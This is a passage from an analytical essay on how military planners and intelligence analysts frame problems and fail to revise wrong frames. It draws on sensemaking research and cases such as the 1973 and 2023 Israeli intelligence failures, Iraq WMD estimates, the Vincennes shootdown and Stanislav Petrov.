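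Critics within the design movement, among them the retired US Army officer Ben Zweibelson, complain that the Army turned design into a checklist, so that a staff fills in one frame after another and then develops the courses of action it would have developed anyway. The Lightning Press extract shows how easily this happens. It puts the heading "Steps of Army Design Methodology" just above a statement that there is no "prescribed set of steps". The advantage of a checklist is that a tired staff will probably do what is on it, but the staff can also finish every diagram and narrative without changing its mind about anything.

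The U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Corps Planning Process* (2026) makes "problem framing" the first and most important of six planning steps. An earlier edition explains that the Corps renamed this step from "mission analysis" to convey its purpose better. The current chapter on framing opens with a line from Boyd's 1976 essay, followed by General Maxwell Taylor's admission about Vietnam: "We thought we were going into another Korean War".

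Marine planners can go back to the problem without waiting for a failure. The manual describes plans as hypotheses and warns that what planners learn while developing and war-gaming courses of action will often send them back to the first step. However, framing usually begins when higher headquarters sends an order containing a mission and tasks, and the commander has to drive the process from there. A Marine planner can therefore reopen the staff's understanding of its task much more easily than the task itself.

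The U.S. Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, a January 2026 article on large-scale combat, compares the daily update brief to a daily mission analysis. The brief gives the staff of a division at war a regular chance to notice that the problem statement doesn't fit the situation. It is less certain that anyone uses the brief to question the statement, because the same daily routine has to produce the next set of orders.

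### Intelligence: somebody else's question

The intelligence cycle begins when a customer, such as a minister, commander or planner, states what they need to know. Agencies collect and process information, analysts interpret it, and the customer gets a report that prompts new requirements. In a military headquarters, these requirements come partly out of planning, and Marine staffs work on the commander's list of them during problem framing. Planners who frame the problem wrongly can then ask analysts the wrong question. An air staff that thinks supplies travel by road will ask how many trucks crossed the river, and may get an accurate count every morning but miss the supplies moving by barge.

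Arthur Hulnick, a former CIA officer, argued in 2006 that policymakers seldom give intelligence agencies much guidance and expect them to warn of trouble. In his account, managers at the agencies mostly decide for themselves what to collect by looking for gaps in what they know. This gives the agencies more freedom to choose questions than the official intelligence cycle suggests, although people tend to look for gaps within the categories they already use.

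Analysts have wide authority over which explanations to consider. The US directive on analytic standards, Intelligence Community Directive 203, requires them to distinguish assumptions from evidence and to consider alternatives, so the border analyst can add invasion to the list without anyone's permission. It also requires them to stay independent of political considerations and forbids them from shaping their analysis to advocate a policy. In decision theory notation, they may change S, the possible states of the world, but must leave U, the scoring of outcomes, to the customer.

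Sherman Kent, who helped found the profession in the United States, gave the classic defence of this separation in a 1949 book. He thought intelligence officers should be close enough to policymakers to get guidance, but not so close that they lose their objectivity. An analyst who has argued for a policy has a stake in finding evidence that it works, and policymakers who suspect this will stop trusting the reports. Willmoore Kendall, a political scientist who reviewed the book, objected that leaders need help in seeing which parts of a situation they can influence. That would give analysts a bigger role in defining A, the set of possible actions.

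The separation still lets analysts raise many doubts about a goal, because those doubts contain a question of fact. An analyst who should not write that starving the enemy army is a bad aim can still write that the army has three months of supplies in store, or that its officers would rather starve than surrender, and let the customer draw the conclusion. This works only if the customer asked, or reads reports that nobody asked for.

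### Targeting: the objective arrives first

The joint targeting cycle, the US procedure for choosing and striking targets, has six phases. It starts with the commander's objectives and guidance, which come from the campaign plan. Staffs then develop and prioritise targets, match weapons to them, get the commander's decision and assign forces, plan and carry out the missions, and assess the results. Analysts can add or remove targets in the second phase, where AI tools such as the US Maven system now do some of the sorting. Legal advice may lead a commander to cancel a strike, but nothing in the cycle requires anyone to ask whether the objective makes sense.

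Assessors could raise that question. Doctrine divides battle damage assessment into physical damage, functional damage and the effect on the whole target system. Suppose the air staff attacks 40 bridges and brings down 36, and road deliveries fall from 500 tonnes a day to 50. Both the physical and the functional results look like 90% success. But the enemy army needs 300 tonnes a day, and barges now bring 260, so it still receives 310. Only an assessment of the whole target system would reveal this, and only if somebody had included the canals in it. None of the three levels covers whether a starving army would give up.

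Staffs have practical reasons to assess only physical damage. A satellite or drone can photograph a collapsed bridge within hours. Estimating how much food and fuel an army uses takes much longer, and others can always dispute the estimate because bad weather and other attacks also reduce supplies. Meanwhile, the staff needs tomorrow's target list, and the photograph is enough to decide whether to hit the bridge again.

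Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025), in *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, suggest a deeper cause, which is that targeting staffs pursue efficiency (saving time and labour) at the expense of efficacy (achieving the purpose of the war). Sensors record what the enemy does, so in their view targeting "does not allow why the enemy fights to be interrogated". Leaving out what can't be measured also excludes insights that might lead the institution to question its goals. Their example is the Human Terrain Teams, which the US and its allies sent to Iraq and Afghanistan to gather cultural knowledge. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde say that headquarters arguably set that knowledge aside as remote surveillance and targeting came to lead the conflict.

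The essay relies on history and has no data on how headquarters assess strikes. The history doesn't isolate the effect of targeting, since the Taliban's return to power had many causes. The essay also overstates the problem in the formal cycle, where assessing a whole target system does look past the individual strike. It is more convincing about what busy staff end up counting.

In Vietnam, US forces measured progress partly by the number of enemy dead. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, recounts that units inflated the figures to please their superiors, and that the count did not show how determined the Viet Cong were. In a later study by Douglas Kinnard, himself a general, only 2% of the American commanders thought the count was an effective measure. They may have become more critical in hindsight, but the result suggests that many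 officers passed on numbers they didn't believe.

Better metrics would solve only part of this. In a 2012 paper, CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, traced senior leaders' dissatisfaction with assessments partly to ambiguous metrics, but also to faulty assumptions and a poor understanding of what commanders expected from them. Even an accurate count of strikes does little to help a commander judge whether the plan still makes sense.

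Greer and colleagues quote a battalion commander in Afghanistan who dealt with the problem by holding only four targeting meetings in the whole deployment, while the staff updated its design every week. The commander called those meetings the best the battalion ever had, because the design work informed them.

### Who can change what

The bridge campaign shows roughly how these procedures divide authority among four people. The all-source analyst in the table combines imagery with intercepted messages, informants' reports and other evidence.

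| Role | Can change | Example | Cannot change alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagery analyst | The description of what a picture shows | Reports barges on the canal | The places that satellites photograph |
| All-source analyst | The explanations and their probabilities | Concludes that supplies now travel by water | The customer's question or policy goals |
| Planner | The courses of action and the draft problem statement | Adds canal locks, or suggests blocking a port | The approved problem statement |
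| Commander | The approved problem statement, the approach and the unit's own objectives | Stops attacking supplies and attacks the enemy's headquarters | The mission from above and the aims of the war |

The division resembles the German mission contract in Boyd's slides and its modern form, NATO's mission command. Mission command is a style that "describes the 'what', without necessarily prescribing the 'how'", in the words quoted in *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*. Everyone in the chain must refuse a clearly unlawful order, but a refusal stops a strike without setting a new aim.

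The person who first sees the barges therefore has the least power over the plan, and their report has to pass through two other people to reach the commander. If the imagery analyst files the barges under "civilian river traffic", the all-source analyst may never read about them. Trust can shorten this route, because a commander who respects a particular analyst may change the whole approach after one conversation.

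If the mission itself is to starve the enemy army, the commander can report that it isn't working and ask for a different one, but a superior makes the decision. Political leaders decide the aims of the war. They are also customers of the intelligence agencies, whose analysts may tell them that a policy is failing but not that they should have different goals.

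## How do people notice that a frame is wrong?

People mostly notice that a frame is wrong because something surprises them. Surprise depends on expectations, which come from the frame and from experience. An imagery analyst who doesn't know how many barges a canal normally carries can look at the enemy's supply line and see nothing odd. But a frame can hide the evidence against it, as orientation does in Boyd's diagram.

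### Fitting data to a frame

The psychologist Gary Klein studies how experienced people make decisions at work. He introduced the data-frame theory of sensemaking with Brian Moon and Robert Hoffman in 2006, based on Army-funded research that began in 2001, according to the *Data-Frame Theory* page of his website. Sensemaking is the effort to understand a situation, often after a surprise. In this theory, a frame is the story, map or script that a person uses to account for the data, so it covers explanations and categories more than goals.

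According to the theory, people use a frame to interpret data while also fitting the frame to the data. One or two early facts, called anchors, suggest a frame. People then use that frame to decide which other facts to look for and which to ignore as noise.

*FOCUS* (Sieck, Klein and colleagues, 2007), a study for the US Army, identified six activities in sensemaking. People elaborate a frame by adding facts and inferences to it. When something doesn't fit, they may question the frame, or preserve it by explaining the misfit away. They may also compare it with a rival frame. If they lose a frame and have no replacement, they seek one, as lost drivers do when they look for a landmark. Finally, they may reframe, which can mean recovering data they had discarded and revising their goals.

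An appendix to the study describes an officer, identified only as "the Major", who served in Afghanistan in 2002. He worked in information operations, which includes influencing local leaders. In June, official reports established that a provincial governor had been meeting US adversaries. Most of the Major's leadership and intelligence colleagues concluded that the governor was hostile, but the Major thought the governor was an opportunist who didn't realise how the meetings looked.

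The Major first elaborated this frame. The governor had no military background, had no known ties to US adversaries in the previous ten years, and actively supported the new government. These facts counted against hostility, and they fitted equally well with a third explanation the Major had not yet considered, that the governor was trying to improve relations between factions.

In July a second report of a meeting led the Major to question his view. The governor then left town for two or three weeks, which seemed suspicious, and the Major was soon comparing two frames, with "one foot" in each camp. Intelligence staff gave him a range of possible reasons for the governor's absence, but operations were moving so fast that the Major and most of his colleagues left them out of their assessments.

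By about 10 August the Americans had learned that the absence had an innocent explanation. When a junior officer from another unit asked the governor about the meetings, the governor indicated that he would keep meeting everyone with a stake in the region. The Major now considered bridge-building for the first time, but he kept his old frame. If the governor knew how Americans saw such meetings, the Major told himself, "I just can't believe he would meet with U.S. adversaries".

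The Major reframed in late August, when he and a senior leader met the governor themselves. The governor listed everyone he had been meeting except the adversaries, and the two officers took the omission as a sign that he knew exactly what they were asking. The senior leader believed the governor was building bridges, and the Major agreed because he trusted this leader's expertise. A junior officer had brought back the same explanation about two weeks earlier, but the Major's organisation had given it little weight because of the junior officer's rank.

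The study accepts bridge-building as the true explanation. Its evidence is the governor's account and the officers' impression of him, but a hostile governor might have told them the same thing. The case is therefore better evidence of how a person changes frames than of whether this person chose the right one.

### What experience adds

Klein's earlier theory explains how experts can decide so fast. In the 1980s he and his colleagues interviewed fire commanders and found that they rarely compared options. In what Klein called recognition-primed decision-making, a commander recognises the situation as a familiar type, which suggests a sensible goal, a usual course of action, cues to watch and what to expect next. The commander imagines carrying out the action and, if it seems to work, gives the order. If it has a flaw, the commander adjusts it or considers the next action that comes to mind.

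The process is fast because the commander accepts the first action that will do and doesn't examine the frame. But the commander also has an expectation of what will happen next, which makes it possible to notice an anomaly. In *Sources of Power* (1998), Klein describes a lieutenant who led his crew into a house to put out what seemed to be a small kitchen fire. The water had less effect than it should have, and the living room was hotter and quieter than he would expect with a small fire. He ordered everyone out without knowing what was wrong. The floor collapsed soon afterwards because the main fire was in the basement.

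The lieutenant noticed that the frame was wrong but couldn't propose a better one. A new recruit, who didn't know how a kitchen fire should sound, would have had less reason to worry. Stories like this are a biased sample, though, because people rarely retell the times when an officer felt uneasy and the floor held.

Sieck and colleagues used a real case from Kosovo to test the effect of experience. US troops had been escorting a bus that took Serb students to college, with one armoured vehicle in front and another behind. When the troops withdrew one vehicle, ridership fell from 60–80 a day to 50–60. When they replaced the other with a lightly armed guard on the bus, it fell to ten a day. Sixty people read the case and thought aloud about it. Twenty were civilians with no military background, 23 had nearly finished information operations training, and 17 had field experience.

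Most participants (73%) identified the fall in riders as the main problem, and field experience made no difference. Fewer asked the questions that could have revealed the cause. Five of the 17 people with field experience asked why the students had stopped riding, compared with three of the other 43, and as many in each group asked whether somebody else was making the students' decision. Only three of the 60 suggested the right answer, that the students' families had stopped them, and field experience did not help with that either.

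Experience therefore helped people ask what the surprise meant, a step that comes after detecting a bad frame and before proposing a new one. Sieck and colleagues took this idea from the psychologist Kevin Dunbar, who gave people a wrong hypothesis about how genes control other genes and asked them to work out the mechanism in a simulated laboratory. Those who kept looking for evidence to support the hypothesis never found the mechanism, while those who tried to explain the odd results tended to find it.

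In Kosovo, the students first told the Americans that they felt unsafe. When the commander sent his teams back to ask why, students said their mothers wouldn't let them go. The Americans had assumed that college students decide for themselves. Working from this better frame, teams visited about 80 homes. Results improved, but only 20–30 students a day rode the bus for the rest of the year.

Experience did not make people more open-minded in every way. In a small experiment with 11 officers, experts spent no more of their effort questioning their frames than novices did, and they tended to hedge less. In another experiment, 60 participants read a version of the governor's story. About half of both the civilians and the group with field experience considered that he might be pro-American, but only 17% of the trainees did. Training may have given the trainees a suspicious frame before they had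 the experience to question it, although the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

### Why looking harder may not help

In the bus case, the surprising fact was in the text. An omission is harder to notice because nothing on the page draws attention to it. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied this in *Fault trees*, using a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. It had branches for faults such as a flat battery or a fuel system problem, and a final branch for "all other problems". People estimated what share of failures belonged on each branch.

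Other participants saw the diagram with several branches removed. Any fault from a missing branch now belonged under "all other problems", so that branch's share should have risen from about 8% to about 47%, but it rose to only 14%. Experienced mechanics did better but still gave the branch only about half the share they should have. The branch serves the same purpose as the catch-all hypothesis that Wenmackers and Romeijn recommend. The result suggests that people will set the catch-all's probability too low if the rest of the list looks complete.

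People also thought a branch more important when the researchers presented it as two. If the analyst watching the border split "exercise" into "annual exercise" and "unannounced exercise", readers would probably think an exercise more likely, even though nothing at the border had changed.

Telling people to search for alternatives may not be enough, because their attention can stay on their first idea even while they try to look for others. In Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), *Why good thoughts block better ones*, expert chess players had to find the quickest checkmate in a position that offered two, as Scientific American describes. One was the "smothered mate", a five-move sequence that strong players know well, and the other was a less familiar three-move sequence. After seeing the smothered mate, the players said they were looking for something better, but their eyes kept returning to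 the parts of the board that mattered for that solution.

The experimenters also used an almost identical board, with one bishop moved so that the smothered mate no longer worked. Players then found the three-move solution, so they had the skill to see it, and the first idea had got in the way on the original board. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from the German for a mental set. It implies that a staff can sincerely report that it has looked for other explanations when it has only re-examined the evidence for its own.

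Sheridan and Reingold (2013) later found limits to the effect in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*. When the familiar move was a blunder, all the experts and most of the novices avoided it, and they gradually looked elsewhere on the board. People therefore seem to find it easier to abandon a familiar answer that plainly fails than one that is merely second best.

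Greater skill also helps. In Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet's *Inflexibility of Experts*, a familiar solution reduced experts' performance to that of players about three standard deviations weaker, but the strongest players were the least affected. The same team's 2010 review, *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect*, points out that the way a familiar solution directs attention also produces fast responses in familiar situations. This is probably part of why recognition-primed decisions are quick.

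Even when people see contrary evidence, they may give it too little weight. In *Expert decision-making in evolving situations* (Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner, 1989), Army intelligence analysts worked in pairs on a realistic battlefield problem. They judged which of three routes an enemy would use to attack and stated how confident they were. They then received three rounds of 15 reports. In each round, three reports supported each of the two most likely routes and nine were neutral.

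The evidence for the two main routes was balanced, but the analysts were generally confident in their first choice and tended to grow more so. They usually recognised when a report contradicted that choice, but they gave such reports less weight than supporting ones, often treated them as neutral and sometimes dismissed them as deception.

A made-up calculation shows how much underweighting contrary reports can matter. Suppose two analysts start 60% sure of the northern route over the southern one, and each relevant report should double the odds of the route it supports. Nine reports for each route should cancel out and leave the analysts 60% sure. If they give southern reports half weight, so that each multiplies the odds by about 1.4 instead of 2, they end up 97% sure of the north, even though they have read every report and can say correctly which route each one supports.

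In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2004), Cheikes, Brown and colleagues found a similar pattern among 24 employees of a research company, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts. The participants read 60 pieces of evidence about a 1989 explosion on the battleship USS Iowa, whose cause is still disputed. The more strongly they believed one of three explanations, the more support they tended to see for it in the next round of evidence (a correlation of 0.31). They reversed the meaning of a clear item in only 14 of 984 ratings.

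The correlation was weaker among participants with analytic experience (0.23) than among those without it (0.47). Half of the participants were testing an analytic technique. The difference was larger among those working without the technique, with correlations of 0.18 for the seven experienced people and 0.77 for the five inexperienced ones. The groups are small, and part of any such correlation could be reasonable. A participant who understands gunpowder may have good reason both to favour an accident as the explanation and to take the next report of an accident seriously.

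### Do these results apply to intelligence work?

Klein has long argued that research on bias underestimates experts. *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, 1993) collects work on decisions in real settings, including a chapter by Marvin Cohen with six challenges to the prevailing view of decision biases. The critics mainly object that researchers take a formal model as the right answer and count every departure from it as an error. A shortcut that fails on an artificial problem may work well in the job where people learned it.

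In the chess experiment, for example, a player who forces checkmate in five moves still wins, so stopping at the familiar solution does no harm outside the laboratory. Similarly, a mechanic doesn't need to estimate how many failures belong under "all other problems", because he can open the bonnet and look.

The objection is weaker against the Army experiment, which used professional analysts and a problem from their own field. A more general reply is that experience builds skill only if people find out whether they were right. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, report that meteorologists, expert bridge players and professional horse-race handicappers are good at judging how certain they should be, and that all get plenty of good feedback. Without such feedback, both experts and laypeople are commonly overconfident.

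Klein came to accept much of this. In "Conditions for Intuitive Expertise" (2009), he and Daniel Kahneman, a leading researcher on bias, agreed that intuition is trustworthy when a field has stable patterns and people have had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Some intelligence work meets these conditions better than other work. Analysts who identify tanks in photographs can check thousands of answers against known vehicles, but analysts who warn of invasions may see only one invasion in a career. An experienced warning analyst's unease may still justify a second look, since that takes little effort, but it is weak grounds for a firm forecast.

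Laboratory tasks also differ from intelligence work in ways that could make them harder or easier than the real work. Analysts at work can ask for new information and argue with colleagues, which should help them. But they may also have to sort through thousands of reports, some planted by an enemy. Changing their minds may also embarrass them, which is unlikely in an anonymous exercise. In the Army and USS Iowa experiments, the researchers supplied all the possible answers, so those studies show how people weigh evidence for the explanations they are given. The fault-tree and bus experiments come closer to showing whether people notice that an explanation is missing.

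None of these experiments varied how much time people had, so we can't tell from them how much time pressure matters. But people can fixate without it. The USS Iowa participants had up to two hours and faced no emergency, yet still favoured their existing beliefs. Haste probably makes fixation worse, as it seems to have done when the Major and his colleagues passed over innocent reasons for the governor's absence.

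People can also change frames too readily. The psychologist Dietrich Dörner had people run computer-simulated towns and regions. Some stuck to one goal they felt able to achieve, while others jumped from one problem to the next without dealing with the whole. Dörner thought both patterns more often resulted from failure than started it, because people who had lost control also lost confidence. Dunbar saw a different kind of overcorrection among very experienced scientists, who sometimes threw out good data because it confirmed their hypothesis.

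## Why have organisations kept a wrong frame after someone questioned it?

In most of the well-documented cases, someone noticed that the frame did not fit the evidence, and often proposed a better one, but the organisation kept the old frame. Usually the old frame could already be used to explain the awkward evidence, and the doubters had to persuade people who believed that explanation.

### Israel, 1973: an exercise on the canal

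Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on Yom Kippur, 6 October 1973. The Agranat Commission (1974), Israel's official inquiry, traced the surprise largely to what intelligence officers called "the conception", the belief that Egypt would not go to war until it had the air power to strike deep into Israel and paralyse the Israeli air force, and that Syria would attack only together with Egypt. Because Egypt lacked the aircraft, they expected neither country to attack.

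Hanauer and Connell (2024) write in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* that Israeli analysts assumed Egypt would not start a war it could not win. This assumption, known as "the conception", began as a fair reading of good intelligence about Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat. But in late 1972 Sadat decided to fight with the weapons he had, aiming to trap Israel in a war of attrition and force it to negotiate the return of the Sinai.

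On 1 and 3 October 1973, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*, Lieutenant Benjamin Siman-Tov, an intelligence officer at Southern Command, gave his superior papers on Egypt's preparations for war. He suggested that the exercise along the Suez Canal might be camouflage. His superior did not circulate the papers, and the head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, learned of them only after the war. Keinon's *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* reports that another officer was reprimanded after warning that Syria would attack.

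The commission found that the forces at the front were larger than ever before, yet intelligence officers explained them as an exercise in Egypt and a defensive deployment in Syria. Their confidence wavered on 5 October, but they still rated the probability of war "low" and even "lower than low". Arye Shalev, who ran the research department, testified that he had been willing to reassess the conception from time to time, but the commission found that his evaluations never departed from it. He may have been sincere, like the chess players who said they were looking for another checkmate while their eyes stayed on the one they had already found.

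Believing the conception also made analysts less likely to find contrary evidence, because Zeira did not use extra means of collection available to him. He had promised the army enough warning to call up its reserves. The army relied on that promise so completely that it had no detailed plan for holding both fronts without them, so doubting the assessment also meant doubting the defence plan.

Zeira changed his mind at about 4.30 on the morning of the attack, when new intelligence convinced him that war would start at 18.00, but it started at about 14.00.

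The commission also criticised the chief of staff, David Elazar, for not recommending a partial mobilisation at the start of that week and an extensive one by 5 October, even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear. He could have acted without deciding which explanation was right. Suppose meeting an invasion without the reserves does 20 times as much harm as a needless mobilisation. Mobilising is then worthwhile whenever the probability of war is above about 5%, and a commander can't tell from an estimate of "low probability" whether it is.

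### Israel, 2023: a plan in the files

In 1974 Israeli military intelligence created a department to stop this from happening again. Al Majalla's *How Israel misread Hamas* says it is known as the "devil's advocate" unit. Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the research division, wrote in a 2007 Brookings paper that experienced officers staffed the unit and that its memos went directly to the head of military intelligence and the main decision-makers. No intermediate superior could stop them, the way one had stopped Siman-Tov's papers.

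On 7 October 2023, attackers led by Hamas, the group that ruled Gaza, killed nearly 1,200 people in Israel and took 251 hostages. The Israeli army's investigation blamed a mistaken belief that Hamas did not want a major war and was not preparing for one, according to NPR's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025). Intelligence officials thought Hamas cared more about governing Gaza than about fighting a war.

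Israeli intelligence obtained an outline of a Hamas invasion plan in 2018 and a detailed version in May 2022, according to Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'*, which takes its title from the Israeli name for the plan. Most senior officers who discussed the plan thought it was a guide for building up forces, not something Hamas was about to do. Southern Command's worst-case scenario was a few dozen attackers crossing at six to eight points. In November 2022, a command document devoted one of its roughly 60 pages to a large above-ground assault, which it called a "raid" instead of an "invasion".

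Ynetnews reports that in July 2022 the head of the operations division ordered preparations for war based on the Jericho Wall plan, but no action followed. Herzi Halevi, who became chief of staff in January 2023, has said he did not hear of the plan until after the attack. The participants in one meeting had accepted the new frame, but nothing changed for the troops on the border.

The most specific warnings came from a non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, the signals intelligence unit, whom Hanauer and Connell call V. She saw that Hamas was rehearsing the plan and wrote that it was no longer "only on paper". According to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer*, the division's intelligence officer called the scenario "completely imaginary". When V contacted the division again in late September, he postponed the discussion until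 after the Sukkot holiday. Border sentries also reported men with maps examining the fence, and in one case their superiors told them the men were farmers.

The head of the devil's advocate unit also warned that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel was moving closer to Saudi Arabia and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering. He circulated papers on 21 and 26 September and made the same argument at two meetings, according to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. His account comes from a letter he wrote after the attack, but the September papers went to decision-makers across the army and government, so others can check it.

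His papers reached the people who needed to see them but changed nothing. By then the unit consisted of one civilian and a few reservists, though Hanauer and Connell doubt that a larger staff would have persuaded anyone. In the published parts of his argument, he explains why Hamas might want to fight. V. had evidence of how Hamas would do it, which would have made his case stronger, but it isn't clear that anyone combined the two.

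Commanders also received the opposite advice. In the weeks before the attack, the army set up red teams to challenge the assumption that Hamas was deterred. At the end of September, they reported that Hamas's leader, Yahya Sinwar, was acting pragmatically and did not want escalation. Commanders could reasonably have concluded that the assumption had survived a challenge.

Hanauer and Connell add that government policy also relied on the belief. Political leaders had expected work permits and money to keep Gaza calm, and had given priority to Iran, Hezbollah and the West Bank. Only three people in the Gaza Division were still studying Hamas's ground forces. Aides woke Halevi at 3.30 on the morning of the attack, and he then told military intelligence to re-examine its information, treating that belief as doubtful.

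Uri Bar-Joseph, a historian of the 1973 intelligence failure whom Milshtein (2026) quotes in *50 years and one day*, thinks the 2023 failure was worse in that most of the military intelligence directorate was wrong. In 1973 many people inside the directorate warned of war, but its chief ignored them. A different chief might have changed the assessment then, but probably not in 2023.

The record for 2023 is still incomplete. In November 2025 a committee under a retired general, Sami Turgeman, concluded that a lack of intelligence did not cause the surprise, according to Israel National News. The committee reviewed 25 of the army's inquiries and found that none had adequately examined the Jericho Wall plan. A separate review of the plan was still under way in July 2026, and in October government critics were still waiting for a state commission, as Helm (2026) reports in *Will Israelis ever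 find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*. Much of the account therefore rests on leaks and on testimony from people with reputations to protect.

### Iraq, 2002–03: dissent on the details

US intelligence agencies judged in an October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the United States invaded in March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country, found no stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

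Saddam Hussein had hidden weapons before, so the agencies assumed he was still hiding them. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors had found a nuclear programme much larger than anyone expected, and analysts did not want to underestimate him twice. The Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report describes a "collective presumption" so strong that the agencies did not use their formal methods for challenging it. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that analysts had in effect demanded proof that Iraq had no weapons.

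An analyst who believes that a country is good at hiding weapons will learn almost nothing from an empty search. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that Iraq has weapons, and five independent searches find nothing. If each search had a 50% chance of missing real weapons, the analyst should now be only 22% sure. If the analyst thinks Iraq hides weapons so well that each search had a 95% chance of missing them, the analyst should still be 87% sure.

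Several agencies dissented, and the estimate recorded their views. Energy Department specialists thought the aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were probably for rockets, not for enriching uranium. The State Department's intelligence bureau saw no compelling case that Iraq had a comprehensive nuclear programme, and the Air Force's intelligence chief thought Iraq's small drones were mainly for reconnaissance.

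These dissents corrected single items and left most of the frame in place. The Energy Department still agreed, on other grounds, that the nuclear programme was restarting. No agency disputed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Nobody proposed the explanation the Iraq Survey Group later favoured, which was that Saddam had got rid of his weapons but kept others guessing, partly to deter Iran.

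A final warning about a key informant on Iraq's biological weapons came too late to change course. On 4 February 2003, the day before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case for war to the United Nations, the only American official who had met the informant questioned his reliability. The Senate report reproduces a CIA manager's reply that the war would happen whatever the informant did or didn't know.

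### Anbar, 2007–08: a unit that kept raiding

An invasion or a fruitless search can eventually discredit a frame, but nothing so decisive happened in western Iraq. In *Target Practice*, Lindsay (2017) describes six months at the headquarters of a US special operations task force in Anbar province, where he was both a serving naval reservist and a research observer. The task force, about 400 people built around Navy SEALs, carried out more than 200 raids and took over 300 prisoners.

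By then violence in Anbar was at its lowest since the war began, and local tribes had turned against al-Qaeda in Iraq. The 30,000-strong Marine force responsible for the province was focused on security and reconstruction. Lindsay coordinated work with the tribes, and he argued that talking, development and broader intelligence-gathering might do more for long-term stability than raids. He often failed to persuade his colleagues. The task force had its own chain of command and could choose its missions.

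Lindsay shows how the unit's information made raids look like the obvious choice. SEALs asked their informants about suspects. Local politics often came up, but the SEALs filed that material separately or did not record it. Analysts then turned what remained into a PowerPoint profile of a "bad guy" that left out the doubts about the original reports.

Units proposing a raid had to describe its likely effect on local Iraqis. They nearly always wrote that it would "disrupt the insurgency" and "send a message", without saying what the message was. They also tended to submit proposals at the last minute, which left headquarters little time to refuse. A higher headquarters tried to shift attention to training Iraqis by requiring two Iraqis for every American on a mission. Units could then answer questions about the intelligence behind a raid by saying that the raid would be good practice for the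 Iraqis.

The results were hard to obtain, so nobody had to suppress them. The spreadsheet for tracking missions had no field for the target's name, so staff could not easily find out how often raids caught their targets. The shared drive held over a million files, many of them duplicates, and checking whether raids helped would have meant matching records by hand. Lindsay calls the effort of collecting, moving and combining data "data friction". Busy staff fixed the problems that delayed the next raid and left the others.

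The frame was less clearly wrong here than in the other cases. Lindsay could not measure what the raids did to the insurgency, he was a party to the argument, and other writers credit special operations raids with crippling the insurgents elsewhere in Iraq. But the task force could not have known what effect its raids had on the insurgency either.

### Minutes to decide: the Vincennes and Stanislav Petrov

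On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. The ship shot down the airliner about seven minutes later, killing all 290 people aboard. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy inquiry, which the US Department of Defense published as *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

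The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the airliner correctly. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* reported from the inquiry that the aircraft was flying slowly and climbing in a civilian corridor, but the crew concluded that it was descending at fighter speed. The mistake began when an operator picked up a military transponder signal from a plane on the ground and linked it to the airliner, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*. A sailor then checked the airline timetable and overlooked the flight, partly because of a time-zone difference.

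Fogarty's team suggested that after the report of a military signal, crew members unconsciously distorted later data to fit an attack, which the team called "scenario fulfillment". The display made this easier because the large screens did not show altitude, so an operator had to compare successive figures on a small display to tell whether it was rising. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended improving the screens.

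Some people doubted that the contact was a fighter. An officer in the control room warned that it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised his hand in acknowledgement. The Los Angeles Times' *Tragedy Without Blame* notes that at least one other US ship nearby read the same data correctly. Neither doubt stopped the launch. Crowe said the captain never received clear evidence that the aircraft was not hostile. As in Iraq, the people in charge wanted proof that the threat did not exist, and here they had minutes to find it.

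Five years earlier, on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at a command centre near Moscow when warning satellites reported one American missile launch and then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently triggered the sensors.

Petrov gave his reasons in interviews from the 1990s onwards. He expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, he did not trust the system because it was new, and ground radar showed nothing. He had worked on the system as an engineer, and told the BBC in 2013 that colleagues with purely military training might have passed the alarm on. He also said he had never been certain that the alarm was false.

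Petrov knew enough to judge the satellite warning himself. A system fault was a recognised explanation, and it was his job to decide whether to report one. The captain of the *Vincennes* had at least as much authority, but he depended on reports from people who already thought they were watching a fighter. Petrov's story has probably become exaggerated, since it relies heavily on his memory. He also did not control the missiles, and his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation even if he had reported an attack.

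### What acting on the doubt would have required

| Case | How the old frame explained the misfit | What acting on the doubt required |
|---|---|---|
| Israel, 1973 | The troops are on exercise | Calling up the reserves |
| Israel, 2023 | Hamas is posturing | Reinforcing the border and doubting a national policy |
| Iraq, 2002–03 | The weapons are well hidden | Weakening the public case for war |
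| Anbar, 2007–08 | There are always more suspects to catch | Giving up the missions that SEALs valued most |
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | A fighter is coming to join the battle | Holding fire on a possible attacker |
| Petrov, 1983 | Five missiles are on their way | Reporting a fault |

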